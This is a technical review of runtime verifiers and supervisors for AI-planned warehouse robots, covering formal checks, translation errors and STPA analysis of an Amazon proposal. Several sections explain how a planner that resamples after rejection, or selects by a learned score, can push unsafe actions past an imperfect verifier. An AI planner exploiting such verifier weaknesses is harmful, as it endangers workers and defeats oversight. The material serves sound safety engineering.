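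The gate approved motion in 39.8% of 1,953 decision cycles. It approved 56.4% in an office with a clear path and none at the top of a staircase. The staircase had no obstacles, so the obstacle test passed in all 361 cycles there, and only the free-floor rule kept the robot from moving forward. That rule relies on the vision-language model to identify free floor, so the gate could have approved the motion if the model had marked the stairs as floor. A forklift at an open loading dock faces the same danger of driving over an edge.

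The 1,953 cycles took only 65 seconds, and the decision changed 31 times, so they amount to far fewer than 1,953 independent tests. Dwedar and colleagues didn't run the robots without the gate for comparison, so the approval rate doesn't show how many collisions the gate prevented.

The gate is also less cautious about people than the reachability checks for road cars and robot arms are. It enlarges a person's outline to allow for errors and delays, but doesn't cover everywhere the person could walk. In 201 cycles it approved a path around an obstacle, and the nearest obstacle was 0.92 metres away on average. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 metres in 1.5 seconds. The limited margin was less dangerous in the laboratory, where the robots averaged 0.09 m/s, than it would be with a loaded vehicle at full speed.

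Dwedar and colleagues estimate that a full cycle takes about 1.2 seconds, most of it spent running the two models. The example vehicle covers 1.8 metres in that time. Each command therefore expires after 1.5 or 2 seconds, and a robot ignores any command that arrives later.

### Accepted plans that failed

Xu and colleagues' SLoSa trials show most directly what can go wrong after a plan passes verification. A desktop robot arm had to stack blocks. A vision-language model turned photos of the start and goal, together with a written safety rule, into a formal problem. A small language model then wrote a plan, which the arm carried out only if the verifier accepted it.

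Two versions of the compact model were tested in 30 trials each. The first was trained on plans that the verifier had accepted, and the second was also trained with the verifier's verdicts as a reward. The verifier accepted 17 plans from the first version, of which 4 failed on the arm, and 19 from the second, of which 5 failed. In total, a quarter of the accepted plans failed.

| System | Tested on | Accepted | Problems after acceptance |
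|---|---|---|---|
| CT-SAFR | Simulated warehouse robot | No figure | 2.4% of outputs still unsafe |
| LEAP | Real tabletop arm | No figure | At most 2 of 15 attempts |
| Reachability gate | Walking robot and small car in a laboratory | 39.8% of cycles | No figure |
| SLoSa, first version | Real desktop arm | 17 of 30 plans | 4 of 17 plans failed |
| SLoSa, second version | Real desktop arm | 19 of 30 plans | 5 of 19 plans failed |

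None of these results comes from a real warehouse vehicle, and the numbers of trials on real arms are small.

The arm failed either because it placed a block imprecisely or because the stack grew taller than it could reach. The verifier could have caught the height problem if the formal description had included a height limit, but catching imprecise placement would have required information about how accurately the arm places blocks. In a warehouse, "put pallet 14 on the top shelf" may be a valid step in a task plan even if the forklift would tip over with that load at that height, so the stability check on the motion has to reject it.

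### When a rejected model tries again

CT-SAFR lets the model retry up to three times after a minor reasoning fault, but stops the robot if an action breaks a physical rule. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of retries in the SLoSa tests, where a model received the verifier's feedback and had at most three rounds. Retries helped the untrained model least, raising its success rate from 0% to 0.5%. They raised the rate from 62% to 68% after training on accepted plans, and from 74% to 77.5% after further training on the verifier's verdicts.

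In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a verifier to check plans while a model was still reasoning. They paused three versions of DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, at points where the text changed direction, for example at the word "wait", and checked the plan so far. When the plan contained an impossible step, the models revised it by the next check only about a third of the time. The models also discarded valid plans. In one type of problem, 84.4% of the largest version's failures came after it had found one.

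SafeInferCom stops the model as soon as a plan passes verification and gives it feedback when one fails. On 500 planning problems, this raised the largest version's success rate from 82.8% to 93.2%. Allowing up to three rounds raised it to 98.4%. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 500 problems. A conventional planner may therefore be the better choice when engineers already have a complete formal description of the problem, and the language model is mainly useful for turning people's requests into such a description.

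New observations can help more than feedback alone. In simulated household tasks, Fan and colleagues' system succeeded in 61.5% of 200 attempts when it could act only once, and in 95% when it could plan once more. But each retry also adds a chance that an unsafe plan will pass an imperfect check.

### The translation gap

All these systems translate a request and a scene into a formal description, and the verifier checks the plan against that description. The translation gap is the risk that, if the translation is wrong, a correct verifier can pass a dangerous plan.

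If a ladder stands in aisle 5 but the model leaves it out of its list of objects, a plan to drive through the aisle breaks no rule, because the aisle is empty in the formal description. If the model turns "stay out of aisle 6 while the cleaners are there" into a rule that ends at noon, but the cleaners stay until one, a plan to enter the aisle at 12:30 passes. If the model writes "pallet 41" instead of "pallet 14", the vehicle may deliver the wrong pallet without breaking any safety rule.

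The order of steps can also get lost. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, have a language model translate household tasks into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The task "Heat water, add tea, serve" becomes

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

where F means "at some point" and ∧ means "and". The formula requires all three actions but not their order, so a plan that serves the tea before heating the water satisfies it. A forklift with a rule of the same form for "lower the forks, then drive to the dock" could drive first, with its load raised. Grigorev and colleagues test each formula with a program that finds errors in its grammar, but this formula has none.

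A bad description can also cause false alarms. Fan and colleagues checked recordings of robots doing household and packing tasks, then examined 58 that their system had rejected. Of these, 28 had video, and in every video the robot completed its task. Some recordings were corrupt, and in most of the others a value fell outside the range the description allowed.

### Narrowing the gap

The simplest remedy is to ask the user for clarification. In *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) built a planning assistant for air transport that does this when it is uncertain about a request. The assistant classifies each request as a lookup, a database change or a delivery to plan.

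To estimate its confidence, the assistant converts the request into a point in a space where requests of the same type lie close together. It measures the distance from that point to the centre of the nearest group, then calculates what share of the known examples within that distance of the centre belong to the group. If the share is below a set threshold, the assistant asks the user a question. The share can be too high, because examples near the centre are usually easier to classify than a request at the edge.

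The assistant chose the right type for 96% of requests, compared with 73% for the same language model without these additions. But Yang and colleagues measure accuracy only on requests that pass the threshold, which leaves out those the assistant would have asked about. They had also trained the model further, so the improvement doesn't come from asking alone. A request can also have the right type but name the wrong pallet. In a warehouse, the system could read back the pallet, the destination and any forbidden aisles before the vehicle sets off.

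Another remedy is to test the description on motions with known outcomes. Fan and colleagues recorded 30 attempts by people controlling the robot arm remotely, and half of the attempts succeeded. Their Lean descriptions correctly classified all 30 as successes or failures. Engineers could do the same with recorded drives, including some that ended in a collision or a near miss.

More examples also reduce false alarms. In two packing tasks, Fan and colleagues used successful recordings to estimate a container size that the data didn't specify. With three recordings, the system accepted 87.3% and 66.7% of new recordings of the two tasks. With 100, it accepted about 98% of both. But acceptance in the first task dropped to 88.2% when the objects changed.

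Neither remedy reliably detects an object that the cameras missed or the model ignored. The vehicle still needs its laser scanner to detect a ladder in the aisle, and even the scanner may miss one leaning on a rack.

### What each kind of check can establish

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and groups them by who or what makes the judgment. It finds that the fewer resources a verdict takes, and the earlier and more often it comes, the less it shows about whether the robot did its task well.

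| Source of the judgment | What a pass can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Someone who understands the task found the behaviour acceptable | Time, attention and consistent judgment |
| Fixed rules or a proof | The plan or motion satisfies the stated rules | A correct description, accurate measurements and a realistic model of the vehicle |
| A trained model | The behaviour looks like a success to a model trained on other data | How similar the warehouse is to that data |
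| The planner's own signals | The planner is confident, or its attempts agree | Whether confidence and agreement go together with being right |

Under this division, CT-SAFR's physical layer belongs with the fixed rules, its vote belongs with the planner's own signals, and its last layer relies on a person. The braking and distance rules belong in the second row, where engineers can state exactly what passing a check means.

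Rules that a language model writes need a separate check. Wan and colleagues compare two systems in which a language model writes the checking code. Eureka, which writes scoring rules for training robots, tests its code against an independent measure of whether the robot does the task. Code-as-Monitor, which writes checks for a robot at work, tests only whether the code runs, so a program that measures the distance to the wrong pallet would pass.

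A trained model can judge things that are hard to put into rules, such as whether a pallet looks badly stacked. VerifyLLM uses a language model to check each step of a plan together with the steps around it. The model can move, remove or add steps. This may catch a forgotten step that no rule covers, but a pass means only that the model found nothing wrong.

Confidence scores don't solve this problem. In Dwedar and colleagues' tests, the vision-language model was most confident about people, who were also the nearest objects on average. A system that used smaller safety margins for more confident detections would have kept its smallest margin from people.

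Fan and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra judge the 30 recorded attempts, and it was right about only 2. Half of the attempts had succeeded, so guessing would have given about 15 correct answers. Such a low score suggests a systematic error, possibly in how the test presented the task, so the score isn't a fair measure of how well trained models can judge.

Engineers can use conformal prediction to give a learned check a statistical guarantee. They run the check on unseen cases with known outcomes and record its errors. If they set a margin to cover 95% of these errors, it should also cover about 95% of later errors, as long as the later cases come from the same source. Wan and colleagues point out that this condition fails when a robot's planner trains against the verifier, because the planner then produces different cases. Retries can cause the same problem, since a model that rewrites its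 plan after each rejection no longer produces the kind of plans used to set the margin.

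## Can a guarantee hold whatever the planner proposes?

A vehicle maker would like to certify the verifier once and then change the planner freely, because learned planners change too often to redo the whole vehicle's safety case each time. This works for the stopping rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved, as long as its assumptions hold. But many verifiers have an error rate because they rely on a trained model or noisy measurements. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when a guarantee from such a verifier holds for every possible planner.

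### What retries do to a 5% error rate

Suppose a person is standing in each of ten aisles. The verifier has one noisy sensor reading for each aisle, and each reading has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that the aisle is clear. The planner proposes a route through the first aisle. If the verifier rejects it, the planner tries the second aisle, and so on until a route passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of *k* unsafe routes is

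1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>

where *α* is the chance of a false acceptance for each route. With *α* at 5%, the result is 40% for ten routes and 92% for fifty.

Even a planner with no aim of evading the verifier can do so by proposing new plans after rejections, as language-model planners often do. *When in Doubt, Plan It Out* (2026) describes a system that keeps prompting its language model for new plans until the planner and the verifier agree.

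The errors may also be related. If one fault, such as a dirty lens, causes all of them, either all ten unsafe routes pass or none do, and the chance that at least one passes stays at 5%. If engineers don't know how the errors are related, they have to assume the worst case, in which no two errors ever occur together and the chances add up to *kα*, to a maximum of 100%.

| Unsafe proposals | One shared fault | Independent errors | Worst case |
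|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 5% | 14% | 15% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

Most planners also propose safe routes. Suppose 70% of a planner's proposals are unsafe, and the verifier accepts every safe proposal and 5% of the unsafe ones. If the planner has only one attempt, 3.5% of requests end in an unsafe motion. If it retries until a proposal passes, 10% do. With the same verifier and unlimited retries, a planner whose proposals are unsafe 95% of the time would raise that to 49%. The maker therefore can't judge how safe the vehicle is from the verifier's error rate alone.

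Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programming. They had language models write many solutions to each task, kept those that passed a limited set of tests, and then ran more thorough tests. For weaker models, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero.

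One possible remedy is to check each proposal several times. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote among enough independent checks makes the error for a given proposal as small as desired, but the proof doesn't cover the planner drawing new proposals. With three checks that each have a 5% error rate, the majority vote is wrong 0.7% of the time. If the planner makes fifty unsafe proposals, the chance that at least one passes is still 30%.

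Another remedy is to limit the number of attempts, but this helps little when the planner has the same sensor readings as the verifier, as it often does. If one of the ten readings wrongly shows a clear aisle, a sensible planner proposes that aisle first, so the chance of a false acceptance is already 40% on the first attempt. The risk depends on how many motions the planner could have chosen from, which is unlimited when speeds and steering angles are continuous.

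### Picking the proposal with the best score

Some robots make this kind of selection on purpose. In *DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy proposes several actions at each step, a learned verifier scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. This increased the share of tasks the robots completed, both in simulation and on a real arm.

*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun, 2026) shows that selection can also make results worse. Verifiers chose among planned motions for grasping a moving bottle, a task in which a randomly chosen motion succeeded 47.5% of the time. One neural verifier did best with two candidates, and its success rate fell to 43.7% with the full pool, probably because a larger pool contained more motions that it overrated. Another verifier kept improving as the pool grew and reached 69.0%. These verifiers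 predicted success rather than safety, but a safety score can have the same weakness.

Average accuracy is therefore the wrong measure for a verifier that decides at runtime what a robot may do. According to the survey *No Free Checker* (by a different Wan and colleagues), average accuracy is enough for ranking behaviour that nobody selected with the score in mind. A runtime verifier must have no group of wrongly accepted inputs that a search could find. The survey notes that robotics researchers have not yet run such searches against learned verifiers.

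### Certifying every allowed action at once

As a remedy, Wan, Xie and colleagues suggest certifying a whole set of actions before considering any of the planner's proposals. The verifier calculates the set from its state estimate, and the planner may choose any action in it. The only error that counts is including an unsafe action in the set.

Suppose the example vehicle is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a rack and measures a distance of 0.92 metres. The measurement is off by more than 4 centimetres only once in a million times, so the verifier assumes that the rack could be as close as 0.88 metres. Holding the speed for another cycle requires 0.90 metres, so the verifier leaves that command out of the set. Braking at 0.2 m/s² requires just under 0.88 metres and harder braking requires less, so the set contains every braking rate from 0.2 to 1.5 m/s².

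All these commands are safe unless that one measurement is off by more than 4 centimetres. The chance that the vehicle carries out an unsafe command is at most one in a million, however many commands the planner proposes.

The stopping rule and the reachability checks already work this way if they allow for the worst case within the state estimate. The commands that would pass form a fixed set, even if the verifier never lists them. Filters based on control barrier functions also work this way, provided the model and the state are correct. A learned score or a vote among a language model's attempts does not, because each verdict has its own chance of being wrong.

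### The theorem and its conditions

Let *x*<sub>t</sub> be the true state at decision *t*, including the vehicle, its load and everyone nearby. Let *A*(*x*<sub>t</sub>) be the set of safe actions in that state, meaning those that break no safety rule and leave the fallback able to work. The verifier certifies a set *Â*<sub>t</sub>, and it fails if

*Â*<sub>t</sub> ⊄ *A*(*x*<sub>t</sub>)

which means that at least one action in the certified set is unsafe. Let *ᾱ*<sub>t</sub> be an upper limit on the probability of this failure, whatever has happened up to then.

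The theorem has two parts. For a single decision, the highest probability with which any planner can get an unsafe action carried out is exactly the probability that the verifier fails. For a run of *T* decisions,

P(a safety rule is broken) ≤ *ᾱ*<sub>1</sub> + *ᾱ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *ᾱ*<sub>T</sub> + *η*

where *η* is the risk that the fallback, or another part of the safety case made at the design stage, turns out to be wrong.

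The result depends on three main conditions:

1. **No bypass.** The vehicle carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set, and otherwise runs the fallback. The planner has no other way to reach the wheels, for example through a service port.
2. **A sound fallback.** Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback works from every state that the certified actions can lead to, except for the risk *η*.
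3. **No reliance on the planner's information.** The verifier may narrow the set to actions that the planner suggests, because this can only remove actions. It may not skip a test because the planner reports high confidence.

Fan and colleagues' system would break the third condition if it were used on a vehicle, because its language model can change the assumed range of a load's weight after a rejection.

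For a single decision, the vehicle carries out a proposal only if it is in the certified set, so it can carry out an unsafe action only if the set contains one. A planner with access to the true state, every sensor error so far and the certified set could propose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one, so no tighter limit can hold for all planners.

If every certified set in a run is sound and the design-stage safety case is correct, the vehicle takes either a safe action or a working fallback at each step and breaks no rules. The chance of an accident is therefore at most the sum of the chances that each certified set is unsound, plus the chance that the safety case is wrong. This limit doesn't depend on the planner, so the maker can replace the planner even in the middle of a run.

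### What is necessary and what is only sufficient

Certifying the whole set is necessary to limit, for every planner, the chance of carrying out an action outside the safe set. It is sufficient but not necessary for preventing accidents, because an action outside the safe set is not proven safe but may still do no harm. If the example vehicle holds its speed when a person is too close for it to stop in time, there is no accident as long as the person stands still or walks away.

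A vehicle whose verifier tests each proposal separately may run for years without an accident because its planner is cautious. Its safety record then depends on that planner, so the maker would have to establish it again after every update to the planner.

Real planners are much less capable than the one in the proof, so the actual risk may be far below the limit. The planner still determines how much work the vehicle gets done, because the vehicle brakes whenever the planner proposes an action outside the set.

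### Adding up the risk over a run

A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the verifier fails once in a million decisions, the theorem's upper bound on the risk is 3.6% per hour, which is far too high. Keeping the bound below 1% for a year of 4,000 hours requires a verifier that fails in no more than about 7 of every 100 billion decisions.

Wan, Xie and colleagues also give a version for the run as a whole. Let *Γ* be the chance that the true state ever falls outside the range that the verifier considers possible. If the verifier calculates the set by a fixed procedure that allows for every state in that range, the total risk is at most *Γ* + *η*. All the statistical risk comes from the state estimate rather than the calculation. But *Γ* has to cover 144 million decisions a year, and it is difficult to keep low unless the sensor errors have a hard limit.

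The range must also cover all the measured quantities together. If the state has 13 independent quantities and each is within its range 95% of the time, all 13 are within range at once only 51% of the time.

The error limits also have to hold for every planner. Suppose engineers measured the position errors with a planner that kept the vehicle in the middle of the aisles, and a new planner drives close to the racks, where reflections make the errors larger. The verifier's error limits no longer apply, even though its program hasn't changed. To change the planner freely, the maker has to establish limits that hold wherever any planner could take the vehicle.

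### A simulated rover with a faulty planner

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, tested a similar guarantee on a simulated rover that repairs equipment and delivers cargo at a lunar base. Their system, which treats the planner as untrusted, allows a reversible action unless a requirement is known to be unmet. It allows an irreversible action, such as pulling a module out of a powered unit, only after measurements confirm every requirement.

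In 21,000 trials with correct measurements, the rover never carried out an irreversible action whose requirements weren't met. These included trials in which the researchers tampered with every plan that contained such an action, and others in which every inventory record was wrong. Under a rule that allowed any action not known to be unsafe, the rover made this mistake in 7% of trials.

The researchers also used a language model as the planner in a more detailed simulation. In 58 runs, the model proposed an irreversible action with an unconfirmed requirement 19 times during normal work, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The system blocked all 23 proposals.

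Wrong measurements weakened the guarantee. A hazardous action occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials when 5% of measurements were wrong, and in 4 of 1,000 when 10% were wrong. Hazardous actions were rare because a wrong measurement does harm only if it concerns a requirement of an irreversible action. More wrong measurements can do harm in a moving warehouse vehicle, because almost any command at full speed can lead to a collision, which can't be undone.

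### A person behind a pallet

Suppose a tall pallet stands at the side of an aisle, and the aisle looks the same to the vehicle's sensors whether or not a person is behind it. The planner proposes to drive past at 1.5 m/s, which is safe only if nobody is there. Wan, Xie and colleagues prove that every verifier in this position satisfies

*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The three symbols mean:

- *ᾱ* is the limit on the chance that the verifier certifies an unsafe action when a person is there.
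- *β* is the chance that it refuses the proposal when nobody is there.
- *δ* measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two cases. It is the largest difference that any pattern of readings shows between its probability with a person there and without. It is 0 if the data look the same and 1 if they never overlap.

If *δ* is 0, the verifier has to treat both cases alike. If it accepts the proposal 99% of the time when the aisle is empty, it also accepts it 99% of the time when a person is there. If the data differ slightly, the two rates can differ by at most *δ*, which gives the formula. With a limit of 0.1% on wrong acceptances, the lowest possible rates of needless refusal are:

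| *δ* | Proposals refused when nobody is there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 49.9% |
| 0.9 | 9.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on how often people stand behind pallets. Suppose someone is there on one of every 10,000 passes, and the vehicle passes 200 times a day. A verifier that always accepts endangers someone every 50 days on average, while one that always refuses stops the vehicle 200 times a day, almost always when no one is there. An operator could accept some risk between these extremes, but Wan, Xie and colleagues consider only verifiers that have to be safe whether or not someone is there.

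They describe three ways to operate safely without knowing whether someone is behind the pallet. The operator can fence off the aisle so that nobody can be there. The vehicle can take an action that is safe whether or not someone is there, such as creeping past. If the pallet's edge is half a metre from the vehicle's path, the earlier calculation for a blind corner gives a speed of 0.32 m/s. If no action is safe in both cases, the vehicle has to stop.

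### Looking behind the pallet

A vehicle can also gather more information, which increases *δ*. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car planning a left turn when a pedestrian may be hidden from view. The car can turn, adjust its timing, creep forward to see more, wait or give up the turn.

Waiting in the same place helps only if the person affects the readings at least slightly. For sensors with ordinary random noise, Wan, Xie and colleagues show that

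*δ* ≤ *s*√*T*/2

where *T* is the number of readings and *s* is the largest shift in a reading that the person causes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If a shoe that sticks out shifts the reading by a tenth of a standard deviation, 100 readings give a *δ* of at most 0.5. If the pallet hides the person completely, *s* is 0 and no number of readings from that position helps.

*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, a companion paper by Wan, Du and colleagues (2026), calculates how much information is enough in simple cases. Keeping both kinds of error at 5% requires combined readings that separate the two cases by 3.29 standard deviations. With the shoe, this takes 1,083 readings, or almost two minutes at ten readings a second.

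They also prove that sensors can distinguish two particular states perfectly and still not provide enough information to certify an action. For example, a stationary forklift can use its load cells to tell a normal pallet from one that is heavier and taller. But however often the forklift weighs the pallet, it can't rule out a top-heavy load that weighs the same as the normal one and requires gentler braking.

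In the rover tests, extra measurements before an irreversible action usually took little time. In 17 of 19 cases, the rover only had to read a serial plate, which took 5.7 seconds. Reading the plate required an empty gripper, though, and in one delivery task the rover had already picked up the cargo. Putting the cargo down, reading the plate and picking it up again took about eight minutes. A verifier can require the vehicle to look behind the pallet, but the planner has to choose a route on which looking is quick.

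More measurements don't help if the verifier's model leaves out a hazard because, as Ma and colleagues point out, better calibration can't make up for the omission.

### What the theorem leaves to the engineers

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance* is a theory paper without experiments, and it assumes that engineers can already calculate the set of safe actions. For a warehouse vehicle, calculating this set is most of the work. It depends on how hard the vehicle can brake, how fast people may walk and how high the load's centre of gravity is. If these values are uncertain, the verifier can certify only actions that are safe for every possible combination of them. Less precise estimates leave fewer such actions, and sometimes none.

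The theorem also assumes a single verifier between the planner and everything that moves. Suppose a forklift has one verifier for the wheels and another for the forks. With the load raised, the first certifies braking at up to 0.89 m/s², which is safe if the forks are still. The second certifies accelerating the forks upwards at 1 m/s², which is safe if the forklift isn't braking. But accelerating the forks at that rate lowers the braking limit to 0.78 m/s², so a planner that picks the highest value from each set tips the forklift over. Wan, Xie and colleagues write that someone would have to redo their calculation of the total risk for several verifiers. Until then, a maker who wants this guarantee has to certify driving and lifting as one action.

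## Amazon's proposed supervisor and the problem of a wrong picture of the floor

A verifier can do every calculation correctly and still approve a dangerous plan if its state estimate is wrong. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) traces how such errors could lead a warehouse vehicle to hurt someone, and proposes a supervisor to prevent it. Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented the work at MIT in March 2026 as a proposal still in development.

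The vehicle in the analysis carries shelving units or single items to picking stations, around the clock and among people, at up to 2.0 m/s. Its laser scanner covers all directions 30 times a second, and a depth camera faces forwards. A neural network combines the data from both. Negri argues that older safety standards don't suit such a vehicle, because they assume that designers can specify all its behaviour in advance, list every fault and validate the vehicle once.

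### A method that doesn't start from broken parts

The analysis uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Traditional methods divide a machine into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents also happen when every component does what its designers specified. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors falsely signalled touchdown when the legs unfolded, as engineers knew they might. The software had no requirement to ignore the signal, so it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

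Thomas (2024) uses a lander of this kind to explain the STPA term "process model", which means a controller's internal record of the thing it controls. The process model recorded the lander as being on the ground. For a warehouse vehicle, the process model is the state estimate and the assumptions behind it.

The method has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that lead to them and the constraints that rule out those hazards.
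2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each command, find the situations in which it is unsafe to give it, not to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to hold it too long or too briefly.
4. Work out how each of these situations could arise.

Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. They wrote the method's handbook, so they aren't neutral. STPA considers only the worst case and gives no probabilities, so it can't show which scenarios are common. In *Applying STPA on Mixed Fleet Factory Scenarios*, Berger, Buysse and colleagues use STPA on groups of mobile robots in a factory.

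### Three constraints and nine unsafe commands

Negri names three losses: a worker's injury or death, damage to the building or equipment, and downtime. Three constraints follow:

1. The vehicle stays farther from any person than its braking distance.
2. It drives at no more than 1.0 m/s within 2 metres of a person and no more than 0.5 m/s within 1 metre.
3. It never enters a restricted zone, and in normal operation it can always move.

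The last constraint makes a needless stop a hazard too.

The starting design has perception software, a planner, a motion controller and a local safety check that either does nothing or stops the vehicle. Negri finds nine unsafe control actions in it:

| Command or message | What goes wrong | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Never comes | A person is within braking distance, but the perception software has missed them |
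| Stop | Comes too late | An overloaded fleet delays perception by 150 milliseconds |
| Stop | Lasts too long | Nobody is there, and the software has misclassified an object |
| Resume | Comes too soon | A person is still 0.8 m away |
| Slow down | Never comes | A person is within 2 m, and the controller has no speed rule for this |
| Slow down | Is too weak | A person is within 2 m, and the vehicle slows only to 1.5 m/s |
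| Change route | Never comes | The map is out of date, and the path leads into a restricted zone |
| Update of the state estimate | Comes too late | The estimated position is off by more than 0.2 m |
| Update of the state estimate | Is wrong | The input is unlike the training data, and the software misclassifies it with high confidence |

The early "resume" is the kind of command that killed the worker under the raised forks in Washington State.

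Negri assumes that the starting design can't detect unfamiliar inputs, track gradual changes or confirm that a safety command has arrived. The table describes this design, which may not match the vehicles Amazon operates today.

### Wrong estimates from working parts

Negri lists nine selected causes, and most of them involve a wrong process model rather than broken hardware. In one, another vehicle drives past and blocks the laser scanner's view for 67 milliseconds, or two scans. A person steps into the hidden area, and no stop command follows. If a gap this long delays the example vehicle's response at full speed, the vehicle needs a distance of 3.05 metres from a walking person instead of 2.77.

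In another case, someone moves a stack of pallets. The vehicle estimates its position by matching its laser readings to a map, so a landmark that has moved can shift the estimate by more than 20 centimetres. Suppose the example vehicle is driving at 1.5 m/s towards a rack 0.80 metres away, but a verifier that takes the distance from the map calculates 1.00 metre. The stopping rule requires 0.95 metres, so the verifier accepts another 0.1 seconds at this speed. It rejects the next command, but only 0.65 metres remain, and the vehicle hits the rack at about 0.55 m/s.

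The motion sensor can cause a similar error. Negri describes a drift of 0.8 degrees per second over four hours of operation. Without correction, a drift of that size would put the example vehicle's estimated position 26 centimetres off to the side after five seconds at full speed.

Some changes are too slow for anyone to notice. New lamps with a bluer light reduce the perception software's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months, which more than quadruples its error rate. Workers start wearing yellow vests that were missing from the training data. The laser's signal weakens without triggering an alarm.

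Delay also makes the estimate wrong, because the estimate describes the floor as it was a moment earlier. In Negri's example, perception takes 22 milliseconds with 20 vehicles, the intended fleet size, and 180 milliseconds with 50. In 180 milliseconds, the example vehicle at full speed and a person walking towards it come 56 centimetres closer together. Negri's stated operating limit is 40 vehicles per zone, twice the intended fleet size, so some of the extra delay could occur within the permitted range. In another example, with 15 people and 8 other vehicles nearby, every component meets its own time limit, but together they take 116 milliseconds, which exceeds the 100-millisecond limit for a stop command.

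### What the supervisor adds

The supervisor sits between the human operator and the vehicle's navigation software and has three parts. The monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, gradual changes, delays and failing sensors. The state predictor runs a virtual model of the vehicle and its surroundings to estimate risk a short time ahead. The decision engine chooses a response, which can be a change of operating mode, a lower speed or an emergency stop. Negri counts three levels of response in one place and four in another.

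*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a similar division for road vehicles. One monitor checks whether the system behaves correctly, and another checks whether the scene is unlike those in development and testing. Either can trigger gradual limits on what the vehicle may do.

Graduated responses avoid some needless stops, but they can be slow. When Negri's monitor detects drift or a failing sensor, the vehicle has two seconds to slow to 0.5 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 2.0 m/s with the example vehicle's brakes could wait one second before braking and still meet this target. It would cover 3.25 metres in those two seconds while relying on perception that the monitor has already flagged as doubtful.

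The supervisor also checks that vehicles receive its safety commands. In one of Negri's scenarios, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command, and neither the sender nor the vehicle detects the loss. Under the new protocol, the vehicle must acknowledge each command within 10 milliseconds. If it doesn't, the supervisor resends the command, up to three times. Four attempts take 40 milliseconds, but interference can last longer, so the vehicle also needs a timer that stops it when regular messages cease.

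Negri's diagram of the supervisor doesn't show it receiving planned trajectories. The supervisor mainly checks whether the vehicle's information is still reliable, which a trajectory verifier assumes. A vehicle could use both a supervisor and a trajectory verifier.

### Testing the speed bands

The stopping rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved can show whether the speed limits near people are low enough. Negri gives no braking rate, so the figures below use the example vehicle's braking and acceleration and assume a person walking at up to 1.6 m/s. The reaction times come from Negri's target for stop commands, which is 95% within 0.10 seconds and all within 0.15 seconds.

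| Speed | Closest distance at which the bands allow it | Distance the rule requires at 0.10 s | At 0.15 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s | Just over 2 m | 3.95 m | 4.19 m |
| 1.0 m/s | Just over 1 m | 1.75 m | 1.93 m |
| 0.5 m/s | Any distance | 0.90 m | 1.04 m |

The speed limits are almost low enough at the outer edge of each band. A vehicle that enters the 2-metre band at 1.0 m/s has enough room with either reaction time. One that enters the 1-metre band at 0.5 m/s has enough room with a reaction time of 0.10 seconds but is 4 centimetres short with 0.15. But the vehicle may keep the same speed to the inner edge of the band. Just over 1 metre from a person, the bands allow 1.0 m/s, while the rule allows only about 0.56 m/s.

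The largest gap is just outside the bands. If a vehicle is driving at 2.0 m/s when a person 2 metres away starts walking towards it, and the vehicle begins to brake 0.1 seconds later, it hits the person at about 1.2 m/s.

A supervisor that looks ahead can reduce this gap, because a vehicle needs distance to slow down. The example vehicle needs a metre to brake from 2.0 to 1.0 m/s. To obey the limit at 2 metres, it must start slowing 3 metres from a person who stands still and about 4.1 metres from one who walks towards it, before allowing for reaction time. The predictor would have to enforce the limit on future speeds as well as the current speed.

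The separate braking-distance constraint may not help much, depending on what "braking distance" means. If it means only the distance the vehicle covers with its brakes on, it is 1.33 metres at 2.0 m/s, so the constraint also allows that speed just over 2 metres from a person. The constraint would still help when braking is weak. If an oily floor halves the braking rate, the braking distance doubles to 2.67 metres, and the vehicle would have to slow down before it reached the first band.

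If the distance also covers the vehicle's reaction and the person's approach, as in the stopping rule, it closes the gap completely. At a reaction time of 0.10 seconds, the bands would be the stricter limit only between 1.75 and 2 metres and between 0.90 and 1 metre. The stop command also needs the wider meaning. Negri wants it within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person "within braking distance", but under the narrow meaning, a vehicle that waits until the person is that close can no longer stop before reaching them.

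### Targets and planned pilots

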